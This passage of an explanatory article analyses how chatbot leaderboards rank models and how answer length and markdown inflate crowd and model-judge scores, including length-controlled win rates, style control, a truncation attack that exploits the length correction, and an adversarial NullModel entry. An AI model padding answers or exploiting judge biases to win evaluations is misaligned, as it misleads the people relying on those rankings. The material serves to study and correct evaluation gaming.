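# Stylistic gaming of chatbot leaderboards judged by crowds or language models

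## How votes and model verdicts become a ranking

A chatbot leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models by how well they answer people's requests. Many requests, such as those for a travel blog post or career advice, have no single right answer, so the organisers ask a judge which answer is better and rank the models by the judge's choices. On crowd-voted leaderboards, ordinary users choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Model-judged leaderboards use another language model as the judge, usually with a fixed set of prompts.

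Crowd votes and model verdicts can both reflect an answer's substance and its style. Substance is what the answer says and whether it is correct, complete and responsive to the request. Style includes length, markdown formatting (headings, bold type, bullet lists), emoji, tone and choice of words. A model can therefore rise in the ranking by giving better answers or by presenting its answers in a way that judges favor. Gaming a leaderboard means raising a score through changes that do not improve substance, whether or not the effect is intended.

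### One battle on the Arena

The best-known crowd-voted leaderboard, now called Arena, began as a research project at UC Berkeley and launched in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company in 2025. Its second name, LMArena, appears in Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation*.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the voting process in *Chatbot Arena*. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types any prompt, such as how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side with the models' names hidden. The visitor can vote for either answer, press "tie" or "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until they prefer one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. The organisers filter out conversations that mention a model's or company's name, since the vote would no longer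 be blind.

Voters get no marking scheme. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that so many different people could hardly apply one consistently, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. They also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. But votes don't record why people chose an answer, so a user who picks the second answer because it names the right cleaning agent leaves the same record as one who picks it because its numbered steps look tidy.

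Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears in the table, and it usually has more by then. They also let developers test unreleased models under an alias, several variants at a time.

### From votes to scores

The Arena turns its votes into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives every chatbot a single number for its strength. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of models A and B, then

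P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The probability depends only on the difference between their strengths, so adding the same constant to every model's strength changes nothing. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It gives less weight to each vote on a pairing that the site shows often, so that these pairings do not dominate. Early versions of the site reported Elo ratings, which are also used in chess, but Chiang and colleagues replaced them with Bradley–Terry strengths because these are statistically better estimates.

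Published Arena scores are these strengths stretched onto an Elo-like scale, on which a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If one model is rated 1500 and another 1400, the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 1/1.56 ≈ 0.64. A 100-point lead therefore means winning roughly 64% of battles, ignoring ties.

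The gaps at the top of the table are much smaller than that. For the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the Arena, listed the three leading text models at 1527, 1520 and 1513. The models in seventh to tenth place were within 2 points of one another, and a 2-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of battles. Between two evenly matched models, a cue that flips one vote in every hundred would open a gap of about 7 points. That was the gap between first and second place, and it would have moved the tenth-placed model past the seventh.

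Arena reports statistical uncertainty with its scores. In early September, an earlier edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gave the leader 1507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes, and the runner-up 1505, plus or minus 4, from 72,099. Those ranges overlap, so it was unclear from the votes which model was stronger. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, running from the best to the worst place that the margins allow, and counts two models as tied when their spreads overlap. The spread accounts for chance in who voted on what, but not for preferences that voters share. If users lean towards longer answers, more votes will measure that preference more precisely without removing it.

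### A language model as the judge

Live voting is too slow and expensive for a developer who wants to compare this week's version of a model with last week's. AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge instead. It started as a development tool for Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. It has 805 fixed instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's web demo. For each one, the judge receives the new model's answer and an answer from a fixed baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, in random order. The judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, outputs a probability that the new model's answer is better, such as 0.7. The model's win rate is the average of those 805 probabilities, written as a percentage, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. By the formula above,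 a win rate of 36% would correspond to trailing the baseline by about 100 Arena points.

MT-Bench has 80 questions, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote by hand for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up turn. The judge, a language model, usually sees one answer at a time and grades it from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues warn that these grades can miss subtle differences between two models and may shift if a different model is the judge.

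Arena-Hard-Auto returns to comparing pairs of answers. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts from Arena users and used a language model to filter them for difficulty and specificity, which left 500. The judge first works out its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's on a five-point preference scale. It judges each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because model judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first. The 1,000 judgments then go into a Bradley–Terry model, as votes do on the Arena.

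Designers validate these tests largely by checking that the results agree with human judgments. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. Li and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 93.2% between Arena-Hard-Auto and the Arena across 20 leading models. Such agreement cannot show that style has no effect on the judge's verdicts, because a stylistic preference shared by the crowd and the model also raises agreement.

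### Taste, habit and tuning

Arguments about style on leaderboards often run together a fact about the judge, a fact about the model and a fact about the developer.

When two answers are equal in substance, the judge may pick the longer one, or the one with bullet points, more than half the time. The model may write long, bulleted, cheerful answers by default, whether or not anyone is scoring them. The developer may also tune to please the judge, by changing the model or its standing instructions or by choosing which version to submit.

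The Bradley–Terry formula makes it easy to see how these fit together. Suppose that what decides a battle is not just the difference in strength, *a* − *b*, but

(*a* − *b*) + *w* × (style of A − style of B)

where "style" is some measurable feature such as length. The weight *w* is the judge's taste. The difference in brackets comes from the two models' habits, and tuning is a deliberate attempt to widen it in the direction that *w* rewards. (Style control, the Arena's main countermeasure, estimates *w* from the votes and takes the term out.) If the judge does not care about length, or if both models write at the same length, the term vanishes and length has no effect.

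Even a small bias toward longer answers can affect a ranking. If voters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a model that always writes the longer answer would score about 35 points above equally good models. In the November table, 37 points separated first place from eighteenth.

Changes of taste, habit and tuning can all move ranks. Taste can do so without any change to the models, as when users tire of emoji or a leaderboard's operators replace its judge. Habit can affect rank even if nobody was thinking about the leaderboard. Many chatbots get their style from training on human raters' judgments of which answer is better, and if the raters liked detail, the model will be wordy everywhere. Only tuning is deliberate gaming, because it alone involves someone acting on the score itself. Tuning can be very hard to tell from habit from the outside, since a wordy model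 looks the same in the table whether its developer was chasing rank or serving customers who like thorough answers.

According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers knew that its judge favored longer answers but didn't correct for this, because the human raters they had studied showed a similar preference. That was defensible as a way to describe people's taste. Length was a rough sign of a better answer as long as nobody was making answers longer just to score well. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's bias, probably more than they could have exploited human biases, in Dubois and colleagues' view.

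Judges can still be right to prefer good presentation. Instructions are easier to follow as numbered steps, and a worked example can make an otherwise unhelpful answer useful. Users also sometimes request a particular style. In one MT-Bench question, the user asks for an explanation of fiscal and monetary policy, then asks for it again "like I'm five". A judge that ignored presentation would be a poor guide to which chatbot people should use.

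Judges can mistake good presentation for accuracy, as the opening example in Zheng and colleagues' paper shows. Two models answered a question about how the US Federal Reserve's buying of bonds affects daily life. One gave three near-identical lines about the money supply, and the other gave three developed examples. GPT-4, acting as judge, reasonably preferred the second answer, since the first is close to useless. But it also called the second answer, which is clear and well organised, accurate, even though its leading example warns that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they tend to bring rates down.

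In a cleaner test from the same paper, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information. They then put the reworded items before the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. Two of the three judges, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1, rated the padded answer higher in 91.3% of cases; GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. This preference is plainly an error, unlike the one for numbered instructions, because readers gain nothing from the repetition. Zheng and colleagues call it verbosity bias, meaning a preference for longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate than shorter ones.

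### Why developers care about rank

By January 2024 the Arena had collected about 240,000 votes. At the end of June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that it had more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, with over 10 million visitors a month. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena ranks when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The only other start-up running this kind of crowdsourced comparison had closed in March, so in practice developers who want to publicize a ranking based on public votes can get one only from the Arena.

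HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reported that Arena was valued at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January. Arena makes its money by selling detailed performance analysis, drawn from its users' feedback, to businesses and to AI labs, the kind of company it ranks.

Model-judged leaderboards matter to developers because they are cheap to run. Li and colleagues estimated the cost of evaluating one model at $10 on MT-Bench or AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard-Auto. A team can run them after every change to a model and keep whatever raised the score. This is a sensible way to develop a chatbot, but it also efficiently tunes the chatbot to the judge's preferences, even if the team doesn't intend it to.

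### What each kind of evidence can show

On AlpacaEval, researchers have prompted the same model to be brief or detailed and compared the results. They have also re-scored the whole leaderboard with a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how each model would have done if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. The prompting experiments show how much a score changes when the model stays the same, although longer answers may also contain more information. Regressions on crowd votes draw on a very large number of real users. However, a carefully built model may both format and reason well, and a regression can attribute some of the effect of its reasoning to its formatting. Experiments that rewrite an answer's style while trying to keep its substance fixed come closest to isolating judges' taste for style, but the resulting texts are somewhat artificial.

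All of that concerns judges and models, and establishing a developer's purpose takes other evidence. One source is Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that appeared on the Arena in 2025 in a variant tuned for chat, which gives a close view of a single episode. Another is an audit of how companies privately tested unreleased variants on the Arena, which bears on how many developers could have done something similar and how much they stood to gain.

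## Length on AlpacaEval: verbosity prompts and re-scored results

A simple way to test whether a leaderboard rewards length is to ask a model for longer answers and see how its score changes. Dubois and colleagues did this on AlpacaEval in 2024 with six models. Each model answered the instructions three times: once normally, once when also asked to "Answer with as much detail as possible", and once when asked to be as concise as possible without leaving out anything necessary.

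GPT-4 Turbo is AlpacaEval's baseline, so this test compared it with its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of the comparisons under the concise prompt and 64.3% under the detailed one. On the Arena's scale, that is a difference of about 310 points, more than eight times the gap between first and eighteenth place in the November 2026 table. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 went from 9.2% to 24.4%. With no added request it scored 15.7%, about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 15.8%, so adding one sentence to the prompt put it well ahead of that model. Extra length did little for Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model whose answers would mostly have lost anyway. It rose only from 2.0% to 2.9%.

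Some of the extra length was probably useful. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reproduces several answers to an AlpacaEval instruction that asks what language people in Argentina speak. One small model replies in a single sentence that they speak Spanish, much like that of neighbouring countries. GPT-4 Turbo's baseline answer names the dialect, mentions the pronoun "vos" and adds a note on indigenous and immigrant languages. Another small model adds a numbered list on slang and pronunciation. Meng and colleagues liked that answer best, though someone who only wanted the name of the language might disagree.

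AlpacaEval's documentation, as reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, compares model judges with paid human raters on about 650 instructions, and both preferred longer answers. When two answers differed by more than 30 characters, AlpacaEval's original GPT-4 judge picked the longer one 68% of the time, and people did so 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of raters in 62.2% of cases, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater. But the rule was poor at ranking models. Its ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking, although the documentation warns that nine is too few for a reliable figure.

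### The length-controlled win rate

Nobody can observe directly how a model would have done with answers as long as the baseline's, so Dubois and colleagues estimated it with a logistic regression. For each instruction *x*, the regression predicts the probability that the judge prefers model *m* to the baseline *b*:

P(*m* beats *b* on *x*) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m × tanh(*d* / *s*) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

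Here logistic(*t*) means 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The three terms inside the brackets work as follows.

- **Model.** θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general strength, like the difference between two Bradley–Terry strengths.
- **Length.** *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of those differences. The weight φ_m measures how much the judge's verdict on this model depends on length. The function tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1: tanh(1) is 0.76, tanh(2) is 0.96 and tanh(3) is 0.995. The first few extra sentences therefore count for much more than the twentieth.
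- **Instruction.** γ_x stands for how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b for how strongly that difficulty affects this model's chances. GPT-4 Turbo might be unusually good at coding questions, for instance, and a model that loses on those is not necessarily losing because of length.

Once the regression has its weights, the correction is a single step. If the two answers were equally long, *d* would be zero, and since tanh(0) = 0 the length term would vanish. What remains is the length-controlled win rate:

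LC win rate = 100 × average over *x* of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

This example uses invented numbers and only two instructions. Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.50, but its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If φ_m is 1, its length term is 0.76. Instruction A is hard for the baseline, and instruction B is easy.

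| Invented example | Instruction A | Instruction B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model term | −0.50 | −0.50 | |
| Length term | +0.76 | +0.76 | |
| Instruction term | +0.30 | −0.30 | |
| Win probability with the length term | 0.64 | 0.49 | 56% |
| Win probability without it | 0.45 | 0.31 | 38% |

The raw score puts this model ahead of the baseline, and the length-controlled score puts it well behind.

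The corrected score depends on an accurate estimate of φ_m. Dubois and colleagues estimated the instruction difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fitted the other weights separately for each model so that a new entry would not change existing scores. As a result, φ_m is estimated only from a model's own answers, by comparing how it did when it wrote more than the baseline with how it did when it wrote less. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the method therefore needs at least some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model always writes far more than the baseline, none of its answers show how it does at equal length, and its corrected score is an extrapolation. The paper suggests prompting such a model for shorter answers.

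### How much the correction removed

Dubois and colleagues re-scored the prompting experiment with the new formula.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
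| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |
| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% to 2.9% | 4.5% to 6.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo's swing shrank from about 310 Arena points to about 70, and Mixtral's nearly disappeared. Dubois and colleagues measured sensitivity to length as a normalised standard deviation across the three prompts, and it fell from 25% to 10%. In percentage points, however, the correction reduced the effect much less for some models. The detailed prompt still raised Claude 2.1's score by 12 points, down from 15, and the older GPT-4's by 12, down from 14.

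It's hard to say how much of that remainder is an error. A concise answer should score lower if it leaves out something useful, but the same remainder would appear if the regression had underestimated the judge's preference for longer answers.

The second piece of evidence for the correction is that it brought AlpacaEval closer to the human votes on the Arena. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues' resampling test of this increase gave a p-value of 0.07, which misses the usual 0.05 threshold, so the improvement is uncertain. LMSYS (2024), the group that then hosted the Arena, also argued that rank correlation is a poor measure of how well two leaderboards agree, because it ignores the margins of error around each model's place. By one measure MT-Bench agreed with the Arena 91.3% of the time, but this fell to 22.6% once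 LMSYS took those margins into account.

Length also affects votes in the Arena. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the Arena's organisers applied a similar correction to its votes in August 2024. A higher correlation with the Arena therefore suggests that the model judge had rewarded length more than the crowd did.

### Who rose and who fell

Dubois and colleagues also re-scored the public leaderboard as it stood on 19 March 2024. The baseline's answers averaged 2,049 characters, so models that wrote less mostly gained and wordier ones lost.

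| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | +9 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO (best of 16) | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
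| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| pairrm-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

A system built on an open Mistral model outscored Claude 3 Opus by 6 points before the length correction and trailed it by 10 afterwards. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained the most in this part of the table. Its score nearly doubled, and it rose 20 places.

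Answer length separated the models that gained from those that fell. Most of the models that gained were proprietary, and Dubois and colleagues found the biggest falls among open models trained on preferences, which are judgments of which answers are better. But Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, an open model with fairly short answers, gained 10 points. Changes in rank can also exaggerate changes in score. Guanaco-13B lost 12 places when its score changed by half a percentage point, because the bottom of the table was crowded and its neighbours' scores rose.

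### Whether open models exploited length

Dubois and colleagues noted that developers of open models might well be optimising for AlpacaEval, and called the re-ranking consistent with the idea that those models had exploited its length bias. The wordy models clearly did benefit from the bias, because they lost the points they owed to length. But the re-ranking doesn't show whether their developers made them wordy to gain those points.

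Training can make a model's answers longer without anyone intending it. Many of these models were trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applied DPO to two datasets unrelated to AlpacaEval, one of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness and one of summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred examples were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but the trained models' answers were on average much longer than both.

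The best direct evidence on motive comes from Snorkel AI, the company behind the Snorkel entry in the table. In its model card, the company acknowledged that AlpacaEval's judge favoured longer answers, that its own reward model (a model that scores answers during training) might do so too, and that this could be among the reasons for the high rank. In a later post, Snorkel AI said that it had asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust for length, and that the change lowered its model's score by almost five points. This is the company's own account and is bound to be favourable, but a company gaming the leaderboard would be unlikely to request a correction that lowered its own score. It is more likely that the reward model and the leaderboard's judge favoured the same kinds of answers, so training the model to score well on one also raised its score on the other.

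Other developers may have had different motives, but developers' reports show how often length and score rose together. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a version of Meta's Llama 2 graded its own answers and then trained on the grades. Over three rounds, its average answer grew from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 characters, while its raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% to 20.4%. The paper notes that length may have contributed. Its human evaluation also favoured the later rounds, which suggests real improvement, but the raters were the researchers themselves, working blind on 50 instructions, and they may also have preferred longer answers.

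A later replication is more damaging. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) applied the self-rewarding method to a Mistral model. The raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, which alone would suggest a large success, but the length-controlled win rate fell from 26.7% to 24.0%.

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme case. Repeated rounds of DPO on a small open model raised its average answer length from 1,376 characters to about 5,600 by the third round, nearly three times that of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Its raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.4% to 57.6%. One answer printed in the paper, to a question about why the moon is visible during the day, is a long numbered list that includes the false claim that the moon is always in the daytime sky.

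This model also shows where the correction is weak. Its length-controlled win rate was 45.5%, lower than the raw figure but still far above the 29.6% for ordinary DPO. Yet it scored 6.41 on MT-Bench, below the starting model's 6.59, and won 18.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 22.1% for ordinary DPO. One explanation is that a model this wordy rarely writes anything as short as the baseline's answers, so its score at equal length is mostly guesswork. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to the training, the answers fell back to about 2,000 characters, and the raw and corrected win rates were nearly equal at 50.3% and 50.5%.

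Meng and colleagues compared nine training methods and reported answer lengths alongside raw and length-controlled win rates. Starting from the same Mistral model, CPO training led to answers averaging 3,245 characters and a raw win rate of 28.8%, compared with 1,808 characters and 24.9% for DPO. With length controlled, DPO led by 26.8% to 23.8%. Longer answers did not always have a higher raw win rate, however. Those from IPO, another of the methods, were longer than DPO's but had a lower raw win rate.

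Meng and colleagues' method, SimPO, scores a training answer by its average probability per token (roughly, per word) so that longer answers don't distort the training. They claimed that it showed "minimal length exploitation", mainly because its length-controlled win rate was consistently higher than its raw one. Their table supports this in three of four settings. In the fourth, the Mistral one above, SimPO scored 34.8% raw and 32.1% controlled, and its answers were about a fifth longer than DPO's. The exception is modest, and SimPO still had the best controlled score there, but it shows why it helps to include answer lengths in the table, so that readers can check such claims.

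Even with length controlled, AlpacaEval does not measure general ability. The length-controlled win rate of one of Meng and colleagues' Llama 3 models rose from 26.0% to 53.7%, while its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. But a model they built on Google's Gemma 2 maintained its mathematics performance, reached 72.4% on AlpacaEval and rose from 36th to 25th on the Arena, so human voters noticed at least some of the gain.

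### Training for the corrected score

Once AlpacaEval ranked models by the length-controlled win rate, developers no longer had a reason to make answers long, and may have had one to keep them short. Liu and colleagues say they left the length penalty out of the first round of training because most of the top models on AlpacaEval wrote around 2,000 characters, which they took as a reasonable length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which also has a model train on its own judgments, includes a setting that controls length. Turning it off gave longer answers, a higher raw win rate and a lower length-controlled win rate.

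In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval. Its answers ran about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. The paper's likely explanation is that training on these preferences made the model wordy, and the length correction then cancelled the benefit.

This kind of tuning seems to have been mostly harmless, since shorter answers with the same content are usually an improvement. But the formula scores a long-winded model on an estimate of how it would do if it wrote less, so length isn't penalized, and the model's users still have to read the long answers.

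### An attack by truncation

The length correction opened up a new way to cheat, which Dubois and colleagues tested. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting chatbot was useless and had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the plain regression gave it a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%.

This follows from the formula. After the cuts, nearly all the losing answers are very short and nearly all the winning ones are of normal length, so a large φ_m fits the data extremely well. Setting the length difference to zero then produces a prediction based on the victories alone, and the chatbot gets credit for good answers it never gave.

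Dubois and colleagues addressed this with regularisation, penalising large values of φ_m during fitting. The regression then attributes poor results first to the model's strength and only the remainder to length. This lowered the truncated chatbot's score to 12.2%. They kept the penalty weak so that it had no noticeable effect on entries that had not been manipulated. The defence is therefore only partial, as 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score.

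Nobody would submit a chatbot that answers most questions with a few characters, since anyone who looked at the outputs would notice. A model that wrote brief answers to the instructions it handled badly and full answers to the rest would be harder to spot. It might gain some of the same undeserved credit, even if its developer didn't intend it to.

### Other ways to correct for length

Dubois and colleagues compared their formula with two simpler proposals from AlpacaEval's users. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for the model's answers that are longer than the baseline's and one for those that are shorter. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

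| Metric | Correlation with the Arena | Sensitivity to verbosity prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Length balancing is easy to understand but fragile, because each group counts for half the score however few answers it contains. After truncation, the few intact answers that were longer than the baseline's would have counted for half the score, which probably explains the 40.8-point gain. Normalisation did surprisingly well and resisted truncation better than the regression that Dubois and colleagues adopted. They preferred the regression partly because its results still behave like win rates, so if one model beats another 60% of the time, the second beats the first 40% of the time. Dividing by a function of length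 generally breaks this rule.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) proposed AdapAlpaca, which gives the judge a reference answer of similar length to the one under test, so scores need much less correction afterwards. The paper compared the Tülu 2 open models, in three sizes, before and after DPO, a form of preference training. DPO raised their win rates even against references of matching length, but raised them more on ordinary AlpacaEval. This suggests that DPO did more than make the answers longer, but that length inflated the gains on ordinary AlpacaEval.

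*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) added a length limit to 802 of the 805 instructions; the other three already specified a length. Each limit came from the shortest of three strong models' answers. A model that exceeds its limit fails the task, and an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so almost half the time. The drawback is that the test no longer shows how a model answers without a length limit, which most people don't give.

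### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval no longer ranks current models. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a reference page by the software company Klu, the maintainers last updated the official table on 27 December 2024, so it includes none of the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Three of the five highest-scoring ordinary entries are systems based on Gemma 2 models with 9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the time. The top ordinary entry has a length-controlled win rate of 78.5% and a raw one of 77.6%. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo can't owe much to length because the two figures are so close, though other features of its answers may have influenced the judge. An adversarial entry called NullModel, designed to show that the benchmark could be gamed, ranks above all of them at 86.5%.

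Researchers still use AlpacaEval to compare training methods. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (February 2026) reports raw and length-controlled win rates with the original GPT-4 Turbo judge. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (June 2026) treats the length-controlled rate as its main result and lists average lengths beside it, much as Meng and colleagues did.

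Other studies use AlpacaEval's instructions without its length correction. In September, *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and a plain win rate, with ties counting as half. It relied on the judge's prompt to deal with style, telling the judge not to treat length or formatting as a substitute for judging meaning. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study from the same month of how much model judges' verdicts vary, also ranked models by raw win rate. It then re-checked its AlpacaEval claims, first on only those prompts where the two answers were within 25% of each other in length, and then with a regression evaluated at zero length difference. The effect of the adjustment varied from claim to claim. The study also notes that length control changes only the overall score and leaves the bias in individual verdicts uncorrected.

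Exact comparison with the published scores has become difficult. On 26 March 2026, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as both judge and baseline, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. The baseline's saved answers remain usable, but nobody can get new verdicts from the original judge through OpenAI's standard service. AlpacaEval's maintainers had added GPT-4.1 as an alternative judge in August 2025, though Klu warns that scores from a different judge are not comparable with the old table. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

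## What the Arena's own votes show about length, markdown and tone

In the summer of 2024 the Arena's ranking started an argument about whether style swayed its voters, as length had swayed AlpacaEval's judge.

### The GPT-4o-mini puzzle

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, a small version of its leading model, GPT-4o. *New AI Models* (Nielsen, 2024) gave its price as $0.15 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $5.00 for GPT-4o. Nielsen thought Sonnet was "almost certainly better", though at 20 times the price.

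The Arena's voters disagreed. AINews (2024) reported in GPT-4o-mini's launch week that the model had tied with GPT-4 Turbo on the Arena. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026), a bank's digest of past Arena tables, ranks GPT-4o-mini second in July 2024, between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the end of August, newer models had overtaken GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which shared sixth place. Claude 3 Opus, the largest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, was sixteenth.

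GPT-4o-mini might have scored well because it was that good, or because voters typed prompts too easy to show the difference between a small model and a large one. When it appeared, some people also suspected that AI companies tested several versions on the site and released whichever scored best, according to Latent Space's *In the Arena*, an interview with two of the Arena's leaders, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang. Voters might also have liked the way the model's answers looked.

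LMSYS investigated the last of these in August. It opened its post by asking why GPT-4o-mini was so good and "Why does Claude rank so low, when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise?" LMSYS released a recalculated ranking, along with the votes, its code and measurements of each answer's style, so that outsiders could try their own controls.

### How style control works

LMSYS's method, style control, adds measurements of style to the regression that produces Arena scores. If *a* and *b* are again the strengths of models A and B, the new regression is

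P(A beats B) = logistic( (*a* − *b*) + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄ )

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one of four features, which are length in tokens and the numbers of markdown lists, headers and bold passages. Each γ is a weight, like *w* in the simpler formula earlier, and the regression estimates these weights and the models' strengths together from the votes. LMSYS then ranks the models by strength alone, which amounts to predicting how each pair would fare if their answers matched on all four features.

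The *z* for length starts from a ratio:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens get 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens get 20/60, or 0.33. LMSYS chose this ratio because the same 20-token gap leaves the first two answers about equally long but not the other two. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33, whether it has 40 tokens or 4,000. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses the absolute difference instead. For headers, lists and bold type, the ratio depends mostly on whether one answer has any when the other has none, and the difference between ten headers and twelve has little effect.

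Finally, LMSYS normalises the ratios so that the four weights are comparable, but it doesn't explain how in its post. The conversions below assume that it used the usual method of subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes a *z* of 1 a difference of typical size.

Like AlpacaEval's regression, style control separates a model's strength from the effect of length by comparing the model's results when it writes more than its rival with its results when it writes less. AlpacaEval estimates a separate length weight for each model, whereas style control pools data from every pair of models on the site to estimate a single weight. This method assumes that voters' preference for length is the same for every model.

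In a hypothetical example of the correction, models A and B each win half of their battles against each other, but A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Even odds mean that the terms inside the brackets add up to zero. If the weight on length is 0.249 and the answers match in markdown, *a* − *b* must be −0.249. The correction therefore moves A from level with B to 43 Arena points behind it.

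### Length counted for most

LMSYS's weight on length was 0.249, and the markdown weights were far smaller. For each weight, the table shows the advantage a difference of one standard deviation would give an answer in a battle between equally strong models.

| Feature | Weight | Odds of winning | Chance of winning | Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 1.28 to 1 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 1.03 to 1 | 50.8% | 5 |
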